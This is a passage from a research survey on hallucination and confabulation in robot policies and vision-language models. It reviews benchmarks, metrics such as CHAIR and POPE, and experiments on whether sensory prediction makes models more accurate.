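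*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) directly compares eight VLAs, two of which it classes as based on world models. One of these, VLA-JEPA, learns latent prediction alongside its movements. The benchmark keeps LIBERO's scenes but changes the instructions, for example to name an object that isn't in the scene. A robot that checked whether the object was there would not carry out the original task.

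| Policy | Completes the task with a valid instruction | Completes the same task when the instruction names an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 79.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93.8% | 78.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 76.8% |
| VLA-JEPA (world model) | 99.2% | 76.4% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 66.0% |
| UniVLA (world model) | 79.8% | 60.2% |
| π0-FAST | 77.3% | 45.2% |
| OpenVLA | 81.8% | 32.0% |

VLA-JEPA did the old task about as often as the other strong models. OpenVLA's low rate isn't a sign of checking either, because on average its arm still approached the original target 88% as closely as usual.

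VLA-JEPA does differ from the other models on one measure, the size of its movements. When a conflicting instruction of any type kept it from completing the original task, its movements were 32% smaller than normal. The reduction was 13% to 20% for the other four models that succeed over 90% of the time with valid instructions. The smaller movements could reflect caution, but an arm that gets stuck also moves less.

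The test is limited because the original object is still in view. A robot that picks up the bottle when asked for an absent teapot substitutes one object for another, which is a milder fault than grasping at nothing.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar results with blank instructions in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They ran six policies from 200 starting positions each, and all six started moving every time. One of the six, Fast-WAM, is a world action model built on the video generator Wan 2.2. It completed a task that nobody had requested in 30.5% of runs, less often than four of the others (43.5% to 94.0%) but more often than the weakest, SmolVLA (2.5%). In its remaining runs, Fast-WAM's gripper still touched something. When the researchers added "if no task is given do not move", Fast-WAM completed more unrequested tasks, and its success on real instructions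 fell from 95.5% to 82.0%.

Jang and colleagues tested only versions of GR00T on instructions that named absent objects, and GR00T doesn't predict frames in this test. GR00T never held still, and it completed some task in 63.5% of runs.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) asked policies to take a different object in the scene. The world action models Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA still went for the original target in 98.3% and 96.3% of trials, and GR00T did so in 96.5%. All three had learned the LIBERO tasks in which a policy can treat an object's name as a cue for a position, and frame prediction evidently didn't prevent that shortcut.

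One possible reason is that a policy can learn to predict the future without using the prediction. According to *Bind-WAM* (2026), Fast-WAM learns from video but skips the prediction step when it controls a robot. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) erased information about the future from the layers that Fast-WAM's action part reads, and the movements hardly changed. *ForeAct3D* (2026) makes a related criticism of other VLAs, that their forecasts aren't tied to the movements the robot is about to make.

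Another possible reason is that robot data is biased towards success, which affects these policies as it does world models. Successful demonstrations don't show a gripper closing where there is no bottle.

Prediction makes policies more capable. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compared four ways of adding it to the same VLA, and all four raised success on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered cameras, lighting and layouts. In *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026), a variant without prediction failed more often while searching for and approaching the object. A policy has to find its target at that stage, so this is the best evidence that prediction helps policies act on what is in the scene.

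The advantage isn't uniform across systems, though. *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus for its own world action model, about 51.5% for Fast-WAM and 85.7% for π0.5, which had already been trained on robot data. These tests also measure how well a robot finds objects that are there, not whether it notices that one is missing.

### Carrying nothing to the basket

A VLA can also act as if it had picked up an object when it hasn't. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination and distinguish three kinds:

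- **Grasp:** the gripper closes without touching the object.
- **Transport:** after a failed grasp, the closed gripper travels towards the destination without the object.
- **Place:** the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

The tests used OpenVLA on LIBERO-Plus and π0.5 on RoboCasa, with tasks such as picking something up and putting it elsewhere. The table gives the share of runs with each kind of error, before and after a remedy called SOUL.

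| | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70% | 44% | 40.0% | 22.9% |
| Grasp | 70% | 44% | 39.0% | 22.9% |
| Transport | 38% | 20% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Place | 16% | 6% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Task completed | 26% | 58% | 41.9% | 54.3% |

A grasp hallucination may just be bad aim, since a gripper that closes a centimetre to the left of the bottle counts as one. A transport hallucination, in which the robot then moves its empty gripper as if carrying the object, is stronger evidence that the policy isn't checking, because the object is visibly still where it was. OpenVLA had a transport hallucination in just over half of the runs with a grasp hallucination. For π0.5, transport hallucinations were about a fifth as common as grasp hallucinations.

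Lee and colleagues also measured attention, the weight the model gives to each part of the image when it produces a movement. In successful runs, attention was concentrated on the gripper and the target. In failed runs with a hallucination, the model gave these areas less weight and the background more. This is consistent with the robot no longer using the relevant part of the image, but the shift could equally be a by-product of whatever went wrong.

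The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a list of 4,096 features, of which at most 100 are active at once. Some features were much more active in hallucinated failures than in successes or other failures, and peaked around the moment of the error. SOUL picks five of these and five features typical of success, then retrains a small set of added weights to weaken the first five and strengthen the second five.

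A simpler remedy, training each model away from the movements it had made in hallucinated failures, raised hallucination rates to 84% and 60%, and the two models completed 0% and 4.8% of their tasks. SOUL also raised the share of runs that a real robot arm completed without any hallucination, by an average of 20 percentage points over 50 runs.

With SOUL, OpenVLA missed the object less often, which seems to account for most of the benefit. Once it had missed, it was nearly as likely as before to continue anyway. It made the carrying motion with nothing in its gripper in 45% of the runs with a grasp hallucination, compared with 54% before.

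### Teaching a robot to hold still

Standard training data contains no examples of a robot correctly doing nothing. Jang and colleagues point out that each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and that some developers delete the moments when the arm is still. They tried to supply the missing examples by replacing 15% of the instructions in GR00T's training data with blanks, neutral sentences or random letters, and making holding still the correct response to them.

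The retrained robot never completed a task when the instruction was blank or meaningless, although its arm often drifted. When the instruction named an absent object, the robot always started moving and completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs, slightly more often than without the extra training. It had learned to recognize meaningless instructions, but an instruction like "pick up the teapot" has a meaning even when no teapot is there.

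Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Leapmotor used examples closer to the problem in *Leap-VLA*. Their VLA includes a visual encoder that learned from about 73 million frames of robot video by filling in hidden patches and estimating motion and depth. Filling in patches is a form of sensory prediction, but when trained only on successful demonstrations, the robot still grasped or knocked over other things on essentially every run in which the named object was missing.

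They then paired scenes with instructions that named at least one absent object, again with holding still as the correct response. This reduced the share of video frames with visible movement to about 41%, but adding ordinary demonstrations from the same scenes raised it to between 66% and 70%. The movement stopped completely only after they also trained the VLA's language component to write a short description of each scene, which would leave out any missing object. The robot still completed all 20 test runs with valid instructions. The improvement came from combining examples of absence with written descriptions, but it was shown in one model on one benchmark and may not generalise.

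A separate output that judged whether the instruction matched the scene at first blocked every task in some scenes. All the mismatched training examples came from those scenes, so it had learned to recognise them. It also gave reasons that cited objects the instruction had never mentioned, a clear verbal confabulation by the component meant to catch the robot's mistakes. Mixing valid and invalid instructions for the same scenes fixed this. The output then blocked 166 of 180 mismatched runs, and its reasons named objects that were absent.

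Both experiments suggest that what the training data covers matters, as it did for world models. Models can also be instructed to check. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) has general-purpose AI models operate a robot arm and tells them that "a closed gripper does not mean a successful grasp". The models must lift the object 3–5 cm and confirm in both camera views that it rose with the gripper.

### Two safe routes and the gap between them

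More data may not prevent every kind of invalid movement. Soh and Lim prove that some action hallucinations, their term for physically invalid movements, result from the way many VLAs turn random noise into movements. The conversion is continuous, so a tiny change in the noise makes only a tiny change in the movement.

In their kitchen-island example, some noise values send the robot around the left side and others around the right. If the noise changes gradually from a "left" value to a "right" value, the movement must also change gradually, so some values in between produce routes that run into the island. These values have some probability of coming up, so the robot will sometimes hit the island.

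To calculate how often, suppose the safe movements form $M$ separate groups and the noise follows a normal distribution. The share of invalid movements $H$ then satisfies

$$H \ge \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)+\frac{W}{L}\right)-p_i\right]-q$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of a movement in group $i$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $W$ is the width of the forbidden zone around each group, and $L$ is the most the movement can change per unit of noise. The small term $q$ accounts for unusually large noise values.

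If two groups each have a probability of 0.45 and the ratio $W/L$ is 0.1, each group contributes $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.45) + 0.1) - 0.45 \approx \Phi(-0.126 + 0.1) - 0.45 \approx 0.490 - 0.45 = 0.04$. At least about 8% of movements are then invalid if $q$ is negligible.

In this example, two groups of 45% each leave 10% of movements invalid, which is more than the 8% minimum from the bound. The bound is more informative as a limit on what any training could achieve, because with a ratio of 0.1, two equally likely groups can't exceed about 46% each. At least 8% of movements must therefore fall in the gap, whatever the model has learned.

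One way to reduce collisions is to favour one group. If the robot goes left 90% of the time, the same formula allows at most about 7% for the right, which leaves at least 3% for collisions. If it never goes right, this minimum disappears, but the robot loses a route it may need when something blocks the left. Another way is to have one component pick left or right first, after which the generator produces only a movement of that kind. This removes the gap, but the result then depends on that component choosing well.

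Soh and Lim state that neither more data nor better optimisation removes the dilemma, whereas Hansen and Wang largely removed their world model's errors by filling gaps in its data. The two results are compatible because they concern different failures. A model can learn from more data what an unfamiliar maze looks like, but a continuous function can't jump, however much data it is trained on. More data could still reduce the number of collisions by training the network to switch from left to right more abruptly, which raises $L$ and shrinks the bound.

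The proof assumes that the robot knows the exact state of its surroundings, so it doesn't explain why an arm reaches for a missing bottle. Making the robot choose among discrete actions doesn't solve that problem, since OpenVLA generates its movements as discrete tokens and still had state hallucinations in 70% of its runs.

Soh and Lim also analyse a planner that proposes up to $n$ plans, one at a time, until a verifier accepts one. If the verifier rejects them all, the planner gives up. When the verifier wrongly accepts a share $\varepsilon$ of bad plans, the chance of ending up with a bad plan is at most $n\varepsilon$. With a 1% error rate and up to 20 proposals, this only guarantees that the chance is no higher than 20%. Checking therefore helps most when the first few proposals are already good.

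### Language models with a list of objects

A robot can also get its plans from a language model. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 such models a household task and a text list of the objects present, and asked for a plan written as goals, such as "soap inside washing machine". In one variant, they replaced the list with objects from an unrelated scene, so everything the task required was missing. The right response was to produce no goals.

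The models often planned to use the missing objects anyway. In VirtualHome, a household simulator, GPT-4o's plans included 61% of the absent objects the test asked about, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 20%. In BEHAVIOR, a simulator with more literal task descriptions, the figures were 10%, 0% and 0%. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The models had a complete list of what was there, so the failure can't have been one of perception. Language models without a body and VLAs trained on movement both tended to try to carry out tasks that the scene made impossible, and they made similar substitutions. One model planned to turn on the shower because there was no washing machine. Another stated that there was no cat to pick up and set the goal of picking up clothes instead.

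A language model can decline requests in ways that a standard VLA can't. Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes replied that it couldn't fulfil the request because the object wasn't on the list. When Chakraborty and colleagues told Llama 3 8B which objects it had invented and asked it to revise its plans, the share of absent objects in them fell from 66% to 25%.

In a small side experiment, three vision-language models were given tasks that mentioned an extra object absent from the scene. They learned about the scene from an image, a list of objects, or both. Qwen-VL included the absent object 32% of the time with only the image, 30% with only the list and 24% with both, and the other two models' rates followed the same order. A camera image therefore helped as a second source to check against, whatever the models had trained on.

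*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a later benchmark of when robot agents should decline requests, distinguishes requests that involve a missing object from those with a false premise, such as a request to close a drawer that is already closed. The robot should do nothing in both cases, but a useful one would give a different explanation for each.

### Can a movement be a confabulation?

A movement is not a claim, so it can be called a confabulation only by analogy. In the LIBERO-PRO examples, the analogy is weak even when the arm grasps at empty air, because the arm moved in nearly the same way with or without the bottle, and with or without a meaningful instruction. A movement that depends so little on either can hardly reflect a mistaken belief that the bottle is there, and is more like a habit.

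A stronger case would be a robot whose internal activity represents the gripper as full while the camera shows it empty. Lee and colleagues describe state hallucination in terms of a false belief, but their features don't show that the robot has one. They chose features that were active in failed runs, which could include a feature that responds to confusing lighting. A better test would train a probe on ordinary runs to detect whether the gripper is holding something, then apply it to runs in which the robot carries nothing. If the probe indicated a full gripper, the movement would follow from a false internal representation, which could reasonably be called confabulation.

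The question is easier to answer for world action models, because the frames they predict can be false in the ordinary sense. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) describes predicted videos that look plausible and match the robot's movements but leave out the step that would complete the task. *GreenWAM* (2026) decodes its policy's predictions as the policy runs. In one failed run with randomised surroundings, the predicted scene drifted away from the real one. In another, the policy accurately predicted that the robot would put the blocks in the wrong order, but nothing in the system compared that prediction with the instruction.

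## Do models that can see describe only what is there?

A robot's movement can be called a confabulation only by analogy, but a vision-language model (VLM) makes claims in words, and anyone can check its description of a photo against the photo. VLMs often get the contents of a picture wrong even though the picture is in their input while they answer, so access to sensory data isn't enough to prevent confabulation. The most studied mistake is object hallucination, in which the model names an object that isn't in the picture or, when asked, confirms that it is there.

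### Counting invented objects

CHAIR, a measure from 2018, works on free descriptions. It uses MSCOCO, a collection of photos in which people have labelled the objects from 80 classes. A program searches each caption for the names of these classes and their synonyms, then compares what it finds with the labels. It calculates two scores:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects named}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

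Suppose a photo shows a person, a dog and a bench, and the caption reads "A person throws a frisbee to a dog next to a bench". A second caption, for another photo, correctly names an oven, a sink and a cat. The frisbee is the only invented object among the seven named, so CHAIR$_i$ is 14%. It appears in one of the two captions, so CHAIR$_s$ is 50%.

If the first caption had been just "A dog", both scores would have been a perfect 0%. Researchers therefore often also report coverage, which is the share of the labelled objects that the captions mention. CHAIR also ignores everything outside its list of classes, so it wouldn't count a wrong colour for the dog or an invented walking stick.

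POPE, from 2023, replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a frisbee in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the picture and half are about absent ones. Some absent objects are chosen at random, some because they are common in the whole collection, and some because they often appear with things in the picture. For the photo with the dog, these might be a toaster, a chair and a frisbee. A model that answers yes for the person, the dog and the bench, no for the toaster and the chair, and wrongly yes for the frisbee gets five out of six, or 83%. Always answering yes gets 50%.

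Some papers report POPE results as an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of present objects that get a yes):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that always answers yes on POPE has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 67%. That score is therefore no better than 50% accuracy.

VidHalluc tests whether a model can correctly identify actions, the order of events and scene changes in videos. Many early models could pick the right action from a list but also answered yes when asked whether a similar action had happened, though it hadn't. GPT-4o did best of them on yes/no questions about actions, scoring 81%, compared with 95% for people.

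Those scores are now out of date, but newer models still do poorly on harder tests. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) gives models several images at once. The 29 models tested averaged 36.1% accuracy, and the two best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored 64.4% and 63.1%. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

### Descriptions of pictures nobody sent

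The usual explanation for object hallucination is the language prior, which is how likely each word is based on text statistics alone. In sentences about people and dogs in parks, "frisbee" is a likely word whether or not the photo shows one. The visual tokens should correct for this, but the next-token probabilities depend on both them and the preceding words. If the visual evidence is weak or the model gives it little weight, the model writes "frisbee" even when the photo doesn't show one.

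Testing a model without an image shows what it can produce from its prior alone. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote questions about images in 20 categories and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

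The descriptions included specific details, such as licence plate numbers and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace, tissue slide and skin photo, 200 times each, without supplying any of these images. The model reported diseases much more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and melanomas were among the most common diagnoses. If a patient's photo fails to upload, such a model may still diagnose cancer.

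Describing an image that was never provided is confabulation in the strictest sense. The description misrepresents both the input and the model's own state, since it implies that the model has looked at something. Ordinary software could easily detect the missing image by checking for an attachment before passing on the question.

The prior also explains much of VLMs' success on visual benchmarks. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This overstates how much the models can infer from the wording, because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. On questions with four options, for example, a model that drops from 80% to 60% has kept three quarters of its accuracy, but random guessing alone would get 25%.

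In another experiment, they trained a small language model that can't process images on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier vision-language model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to features of X-rays it couldn't see. A good score on a visual benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers depend on the images.

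An experiment without images can't show how often the prior causes mistakes when there is an image. Contrastive decoding, which Sicong Leng and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives some evidence on this. It runs the model twice for every token, once with the real image $v$ and once with a distorted copy $v'$, and then penalises tokens that are likely even with the distorted copy:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\log p(y \mid v) - \alpha \log p(y \mid v')$$

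Suppose the model gives "frisbee" a probability of 40% and "bench" 30% when describing the dog photo, so ordinary decoding favours "frisbee". With the distorted copy, it gives "frisbee" 60% and "bench" 10%. With $\alpha = 1$, the ranking depends on the first probability squared divided by the second, which is 0.27 for "frisbee" and 0.9 for "bench", so "bench" ranks higher. In Leng and colleagues' tests, this method reduced object hallucination in several models without retraining. So in some of the cases where a model would have named an absent object, it had the visual information, but the prior outweighed it.

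### Boxes around things that aren't there

If a model relies too much on likely words, tying its words to parts of the picture might help. Several papers had reported that it does, and Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) checked this in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* by testing two kinds of exercise. In one, the model gets a description such as "the man in the red shirt" and outputs the coordinates of a box around him, or gets the box and outputs a description. In the other, it writes a caption and gives a box for each object it mentions.

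The researchers built VLMs from three language models and the image encoder CLIP, and tried a second kind of connector with one of the language models. They trained each of these four designs with neither exercise, with each one alone, and with both, making 16 models. The exercises did teach the models to locate things. After training with both, the version built on the language model Vicuna drew a sufficiently accurate box 65% to 74% of the time.

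The table gives the share of named objects that were invented (CHAIR$_i$) in captions of about 10 and about 95 words. The photos come from Objects365, a dataset the models hadn't trained on.

| Design | Short captions, no exercises | Short captions, both exercises | Long captions, no exercises | Long captions, both exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 12.4% | 12.6% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Phi-3 | 13.0% | 12.3% | 27.2% | 27.7% |
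| Llama-3 | 14.5% | 12.5% | 30.8% | 26.4% |
| Vicuna, second connector | 15.8% | 16.7% | 31.5% | 35.1% |

Llama-3 improved somewhat, but the model with the second connector got worse by nearly as much. Across the four designs, the average share in long captions went from 28.9% to 28.8%. Geigle and colleagues conclude that the exercises have little to no effect on object hallucination.

Requiring the trained models to draw boxes while they wrote a caption slightly lowered the share of invented objects, by up to 2.4 percentage points on Objects365, but the captions also mentioned fewer objects. Some of the boxes were invented too. In one caption, a model described a woman who wasn't in the picture and gave coordinates for her. In another, it correctly drew a box around a rhinoceros but called it an elephant. The language model predicts coordinates as tokens, just as it does words, so they can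 be wrong for the same reasons.

Geigle and colleagues give two reasons why earlier papers found a benefit. Those papers relied on yes/no questions, which are only a stand-in for what a model writes on its own. They also used MSCOCO photos, which appear in the training data of most VLMs. In short captions, the 16 models invented 3% to 5% of objects on MSCOCO and 12% to 17% on Objects365. Part of that gap may be due to Objects365 having 365 object classes, compared with 80 in MSCOCO, which leaves more room for error.

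Their POPE results show that gains on a familiar dataset may not carry over to unfamiliar objects. With both exercises, the Vicuna model's accuracy on questions about common absent objects rose from 84.0% to 86.1% on MSCOCO but fell from 74.5% to 72.5% on Objects365, where the objects were outside the 80 MSCOCO classes. With Llama-3, the box-drawing exercise raised accuracy on the hardest Objects365 questions from 58.2% to 64.6% but lowered it on the easiest from 78.5% to 70.5%. A greater tendency to answer no would produce this pattern, because it helps when a plausible object is absent but hurts when the object is present.

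The models in these experiments were small and trained on less data than many others, so a benefit might still appear at larger scale. More recent comparisons varied other parts of the design and don't overturn the result. For example, *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (2026) found modest gains from a version of CLIP that takes higher-resolution images.

Training a model to correct wrong captions may work better than having it locate objects. In *Can Hallucination Correction Improve Video-Language Alignment?*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked a video model whether a woman was bending down to grab an object, and it gave "yes" a probability of 85%. It gave the same probability when they changed the caption to say she was standing up. They then trained the model on pairs of videos and captions, and had it rewrite any caption that was wrong. Its accuracy at telling right captions from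 subtly wrong ones rose from 57.0% to 64.8%, where guessing gives 50% and people get 94.4%. It didn't get better at detecting reversed events. The image encoder stayed frozen, so the gains came from better use of information it already supplied.

### Do longer answers drift away from the picture?

In the table from Geigle and colleagues, the share of invented objects roughly doubles between short and long captions. The number of invented objects per caption rises even faster, because long captions name more objects. For the Vicuna model without the exercises, that number goes from about 0.2 to 1.9.

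One explanation is that the model's attention to the image fades as its text grows, since it bases each new token on both the image and the text so far. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how this leads models to add details that fit the text but not the image. For example, a caption that mentions a frisbee might then describe a dog leaping to catch it.

The caption results are consistent with this but don't prove it. A long description has to go beyond the obvious objects to small and half-hidden ones, which are harder to identify. The training data may also have contributed. Geigle and colleagues' models learned to write long captions from examples by GPT-4, which had worked from short captions and lists of objects without seeing the photos. Any other detail in those examples was a guess, so they trained the models to confabulate.

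If attention fades with length, models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering should be affected more. Fang and colleagues tested this with TruthfulVQA, a set of about 5,000 images, most of them chosen because they are misleading. The images include optical illusions, cropped scenes and manipulated objects. Each comes with three multiple-choice questions. The first is about something simple, such as the number of people. The second contains a misleading hint, such as "Approximately how far is the sun from the person's foot?" The third builds on a false premise, such as that horses are as intelligent as five-year-old children and so might be able to play the accordion.

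Average accuracy across more than 50 models was 81.9% on the first kind of question, 55.4% on the second and 45.0% on the third. The image was the same each time, so the drop comes from the questions. Some of the drop may have occurred because the questions were harder, not because they were deceptive, but the results are consistent with models following the user's words when the picture contradicts them.

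Models tuned for longer reasoning consistently did worse than ordinary chat models from the same family. They were also less well calibrated. On average, the confidence of the reasoning model QVQ-72B differed from its accuracy by 33 percentage points, compared with 19 for the chat model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning models settling on one interpretation early and then elaborating on it, while chat models are more cautious.

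Tuning changes many things besides the length of the reasoning, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length. Another experiment comes closer because the researchers left five chat models unchanged and told them to reason step by step. All five lost accuracy, by 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues call the pattern an inverse scaling law, which is a strong term for results from a limited set of models, all from 2025 or earlier. Asadi and colleagues found that extended reasoning made newer models more accurate on ordinary benchmarks whether or not the models had the images, so the improvement can't have come only from looking more carefully. The two results are compatible, because working out the likely answer from the wording helps on a benchmark with predictable questions and hurts when the wording is misleading.

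### Does it matter how the encoder learned?

Most of these VLMs use an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP and its relative SigLIP, for example, are trained to represent an image and its caption as similar vectors. Captions mention only a few features of a scene, so such an encoder may discard details that captions leave out. An encoder trained to predict video might keep more of these details, leaving the language model less to guess.

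The best-known system of this kind is the V-JEPA 2 encoder joined to a language model. Besides its 84.0 on PerceptionTest, it scored 76.9 on TempCompass, which tests things like speed, direction and the order of events. These scores measure accuracy, not how often the model makes things up. A multiple-choice test forces a model to answer even when it doesn't know, and counts lucky guesses as correct. It also can't show what the model would invent in a free description. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) points out that the PerceptionTest score comes from a model trained on that benchmark's own practice questions.

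No controlled study seems to have measured whether video prediction reduces hallucination. Such a study would have to take one encoder trained to predict video and another trained on captions, connect each to a copy of the same language model, train both systems in the same way and count their hallucinations. Outsiders can't easily run such tests on Meta's systems. Meta has released the V-JEPA 2 encoder but not the version with a language model, and *Clipstral* (2026) left a related system, VL-JEPA, out of its comparisons because VL-JEPA isn't open source.

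VL-JEPA (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) is built on a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. It predicts a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, rather than writing the answer token by token, and then picks the candidate answer closest to that prediction. It is therefore the nearest model to LeCun's approach that has been tested for hallucination. It scored 85.7% on POPE, nearly the same as LLaVA-1.5-7B (85.9%), an older VLM with a CLIP encoder, and slightly below the small model SmolVLM-2B (87.5%).

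On a second version of POPE, it got 86.3%, ahead of some much larger models but behind Qwen2-VL-2B (91.3%). The models differ in size, training data and almost everything else, so these results can't show whether the encoder helped or hurt. Still, a system that combines latent prediction of video with latent prediction of answers can misjudge about one object in seven. Chen and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, but it compared two ways of producing answers with the same encoder and measured captioning and classification.

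In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) joined 70 vision encoders to each of three small language models and kept the training the same. None of the encoders had learned by predicting video, but one, I-JEPA, had learned by latent prediction on still images. The table compares its F1 scores on POPE with those of CLIP and of DINOv2, an encoder that also learned from images without captions but by a different method.

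| Encoder | With Qwen3 | With Qwen2.5 | With SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 83.0 | 72.3 | 66.7 |
| CLIP | 85.2 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
| DINOv2, largest version | 87.5 | 88.8 | 67.4 |

With SmolLM2, all three encoders score about what a model would get by always answering yes, so that column can't be used to judge them. In the other two columns, I-JEPA comes last. The lack of captions in its training can't be the whole reason, since DINOv2, which also trained without them, did about as well as CLIP. Small gaps also mean little here, because with Qwen3, one version of a SigLIP encoder scored 89.3 and a higher-resolution version of the same encoder scored 74.8.

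The encoders also learned from very different amounts of data. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) notes that CLIP and SigLIP were trained on up to 100 times as much data as DINO, the family DINOv2 belongs to. To separate the effects of captions and data, the researchers trained a CLIP and a DINO encoder of the same design on the same ten million images. Nobody seems to have run a similarly controlled comparison that includes a video-prediction encoder and tests for hallucination.

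Kim and colleagues come closest for video, though they also measure accuracy. They trained four versions of a two-billion-parameter VLM, two with a V-JEPA encoder and two with SigLIP. For each encoder, one version learned from ordinary captions and questions, and the other also learned from pairs of altered clips that differ only in the feature the question is about. For example, one clip shows a person closing a rice cooker, and the same clip played backwards shows the person opening it. The question is the same for both, so the model can answer correctly only by using the motion. These extra examples made up about 6% of the training data.

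The table shows accuracy on questions from existing video benchmarks, partway through training.

| Encoder | Training | Direction | Speed | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Ordinary | 39.9% | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| SigLIP | With altered clips | 40.0% | 45.4% | 62.6% |
| V-JEPA | Ordinary | 59.7% | 32.4% | 64.1% |
| V-JEPA | With altered clips | 63.3% | 65.3% | 63.7% |

V-JEPA had a clear advantage over SigLIP on direction, even before the altered clips were added. This is the best evidence that sensory prediction can make a model's statements about a video more accurate. On speed, V-JEPA was no better than SigLIP until those clips were added. Using V-JEPA made almost no difference to general knowledge.

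To find out why, Kim and colleagues traced the information about speed through the system. On each of 540 test items, the model had to compare two speeds and choose one of three answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. A probe could get the right answer from the V-JEPA encoder's output 87% of the time and from the connector's output 84% of the time, but the VLM with ordinary training was right only 34% of the time. It gave the same answer in 89% of cases when the researchers changed the speed of the clip.

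The model thus gave definite answers about speed that had almost nothing to do with the actual speed, although the right answer was in its input. The robot policy Fast-WAM similarly learned to predict the future but barely used that information when it moved. After training with the altered clips, the VLM with V-JEPA got 93% of the speed items right. With SigLIP, it got 35% right after the same amount of training and only 56% by the end.

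SigLIP is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it processes each frame separately. Kim and colleagues therefore also examined ViCLIP, which processes all the frames together but learned from captions. A probe was used to distinguish normal from half-speed clips, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Its accuracy was 70% with ViCLIP, 74% with SigLIP, 77% with VideoMAE (which learned by predicting missing pixels) and 81% to 85% with two V-JEPA encoders. The training objective therefore seems to matter, although these encoders differ in other ways too.

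Most captions and questions don't depend on speed, so ordinary training does little to teach the language model to use what the encoder has learned about speed. Better encoders can reduce confabulation about a video only if the language model learns to rely on them. Kim and colleagues have released their trained models, so other researchers could now run CHAIR-style tests and VidHalluc on a VLM with a V-JEPA encoder. Kim and colleagues don't expect such a VLM to read text in pictures well, because its encoder learned from video. It might correctly describe which way a bottle is moving but make up what is printed on the label.

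## Does training on images, video or actions make a model's words more truthful?

A model can check a statement about a video against the video. The strong claim is that training on sensory data also makes a model more truthful about things it can't check by looking, such as birthdays and court cases. To test this, researchers can train a language model on images, video or movements, then ask it questions using only text.

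### Training with pictures, testing with words

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported in *Sight Beyond Text*, an early test of this kind, that training with pictures made language models more truthful. They turned six small models from the LLaMA family into vision-language models. They first trained a connector between the image encoder and the language model on 595,000 captioned images, then trained the connector and language model together on 80,000 instructions about pictures, each with an example answer. Afterwards they removed the image encoder and connector and tested the language model alone.

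The test was TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans designed to find out whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. One question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and many people would wrongly say that you get arthritis. In the multiple-choice version known as MC2, the model doesn't write anything. A program looks up the probability the model gives to each listed answer and calculates how much of it goes to the true ones:

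$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum p(\text{true answers})}{\sum p(\text{true answers}) + \sum p(\text{false answers})}$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 to two true answers, and 0.04 and 0.03 to two false ones, it scores 30% on that question.

The table gives the MC2 scores. Full tuning changes all of the language model's weights. Light tuning uses a method called LoRA, which keeps those weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

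| Language model | Before | After full tuning | After light tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA2-chat | 44.6% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| LLaMA | 34.1% | 35.8% | not reported |
| Vicuna | 47.0% | 35.8% | not reported |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 34.6% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| OpenAlpaca-3B | 34.2% | 34.2% | 38.0% |

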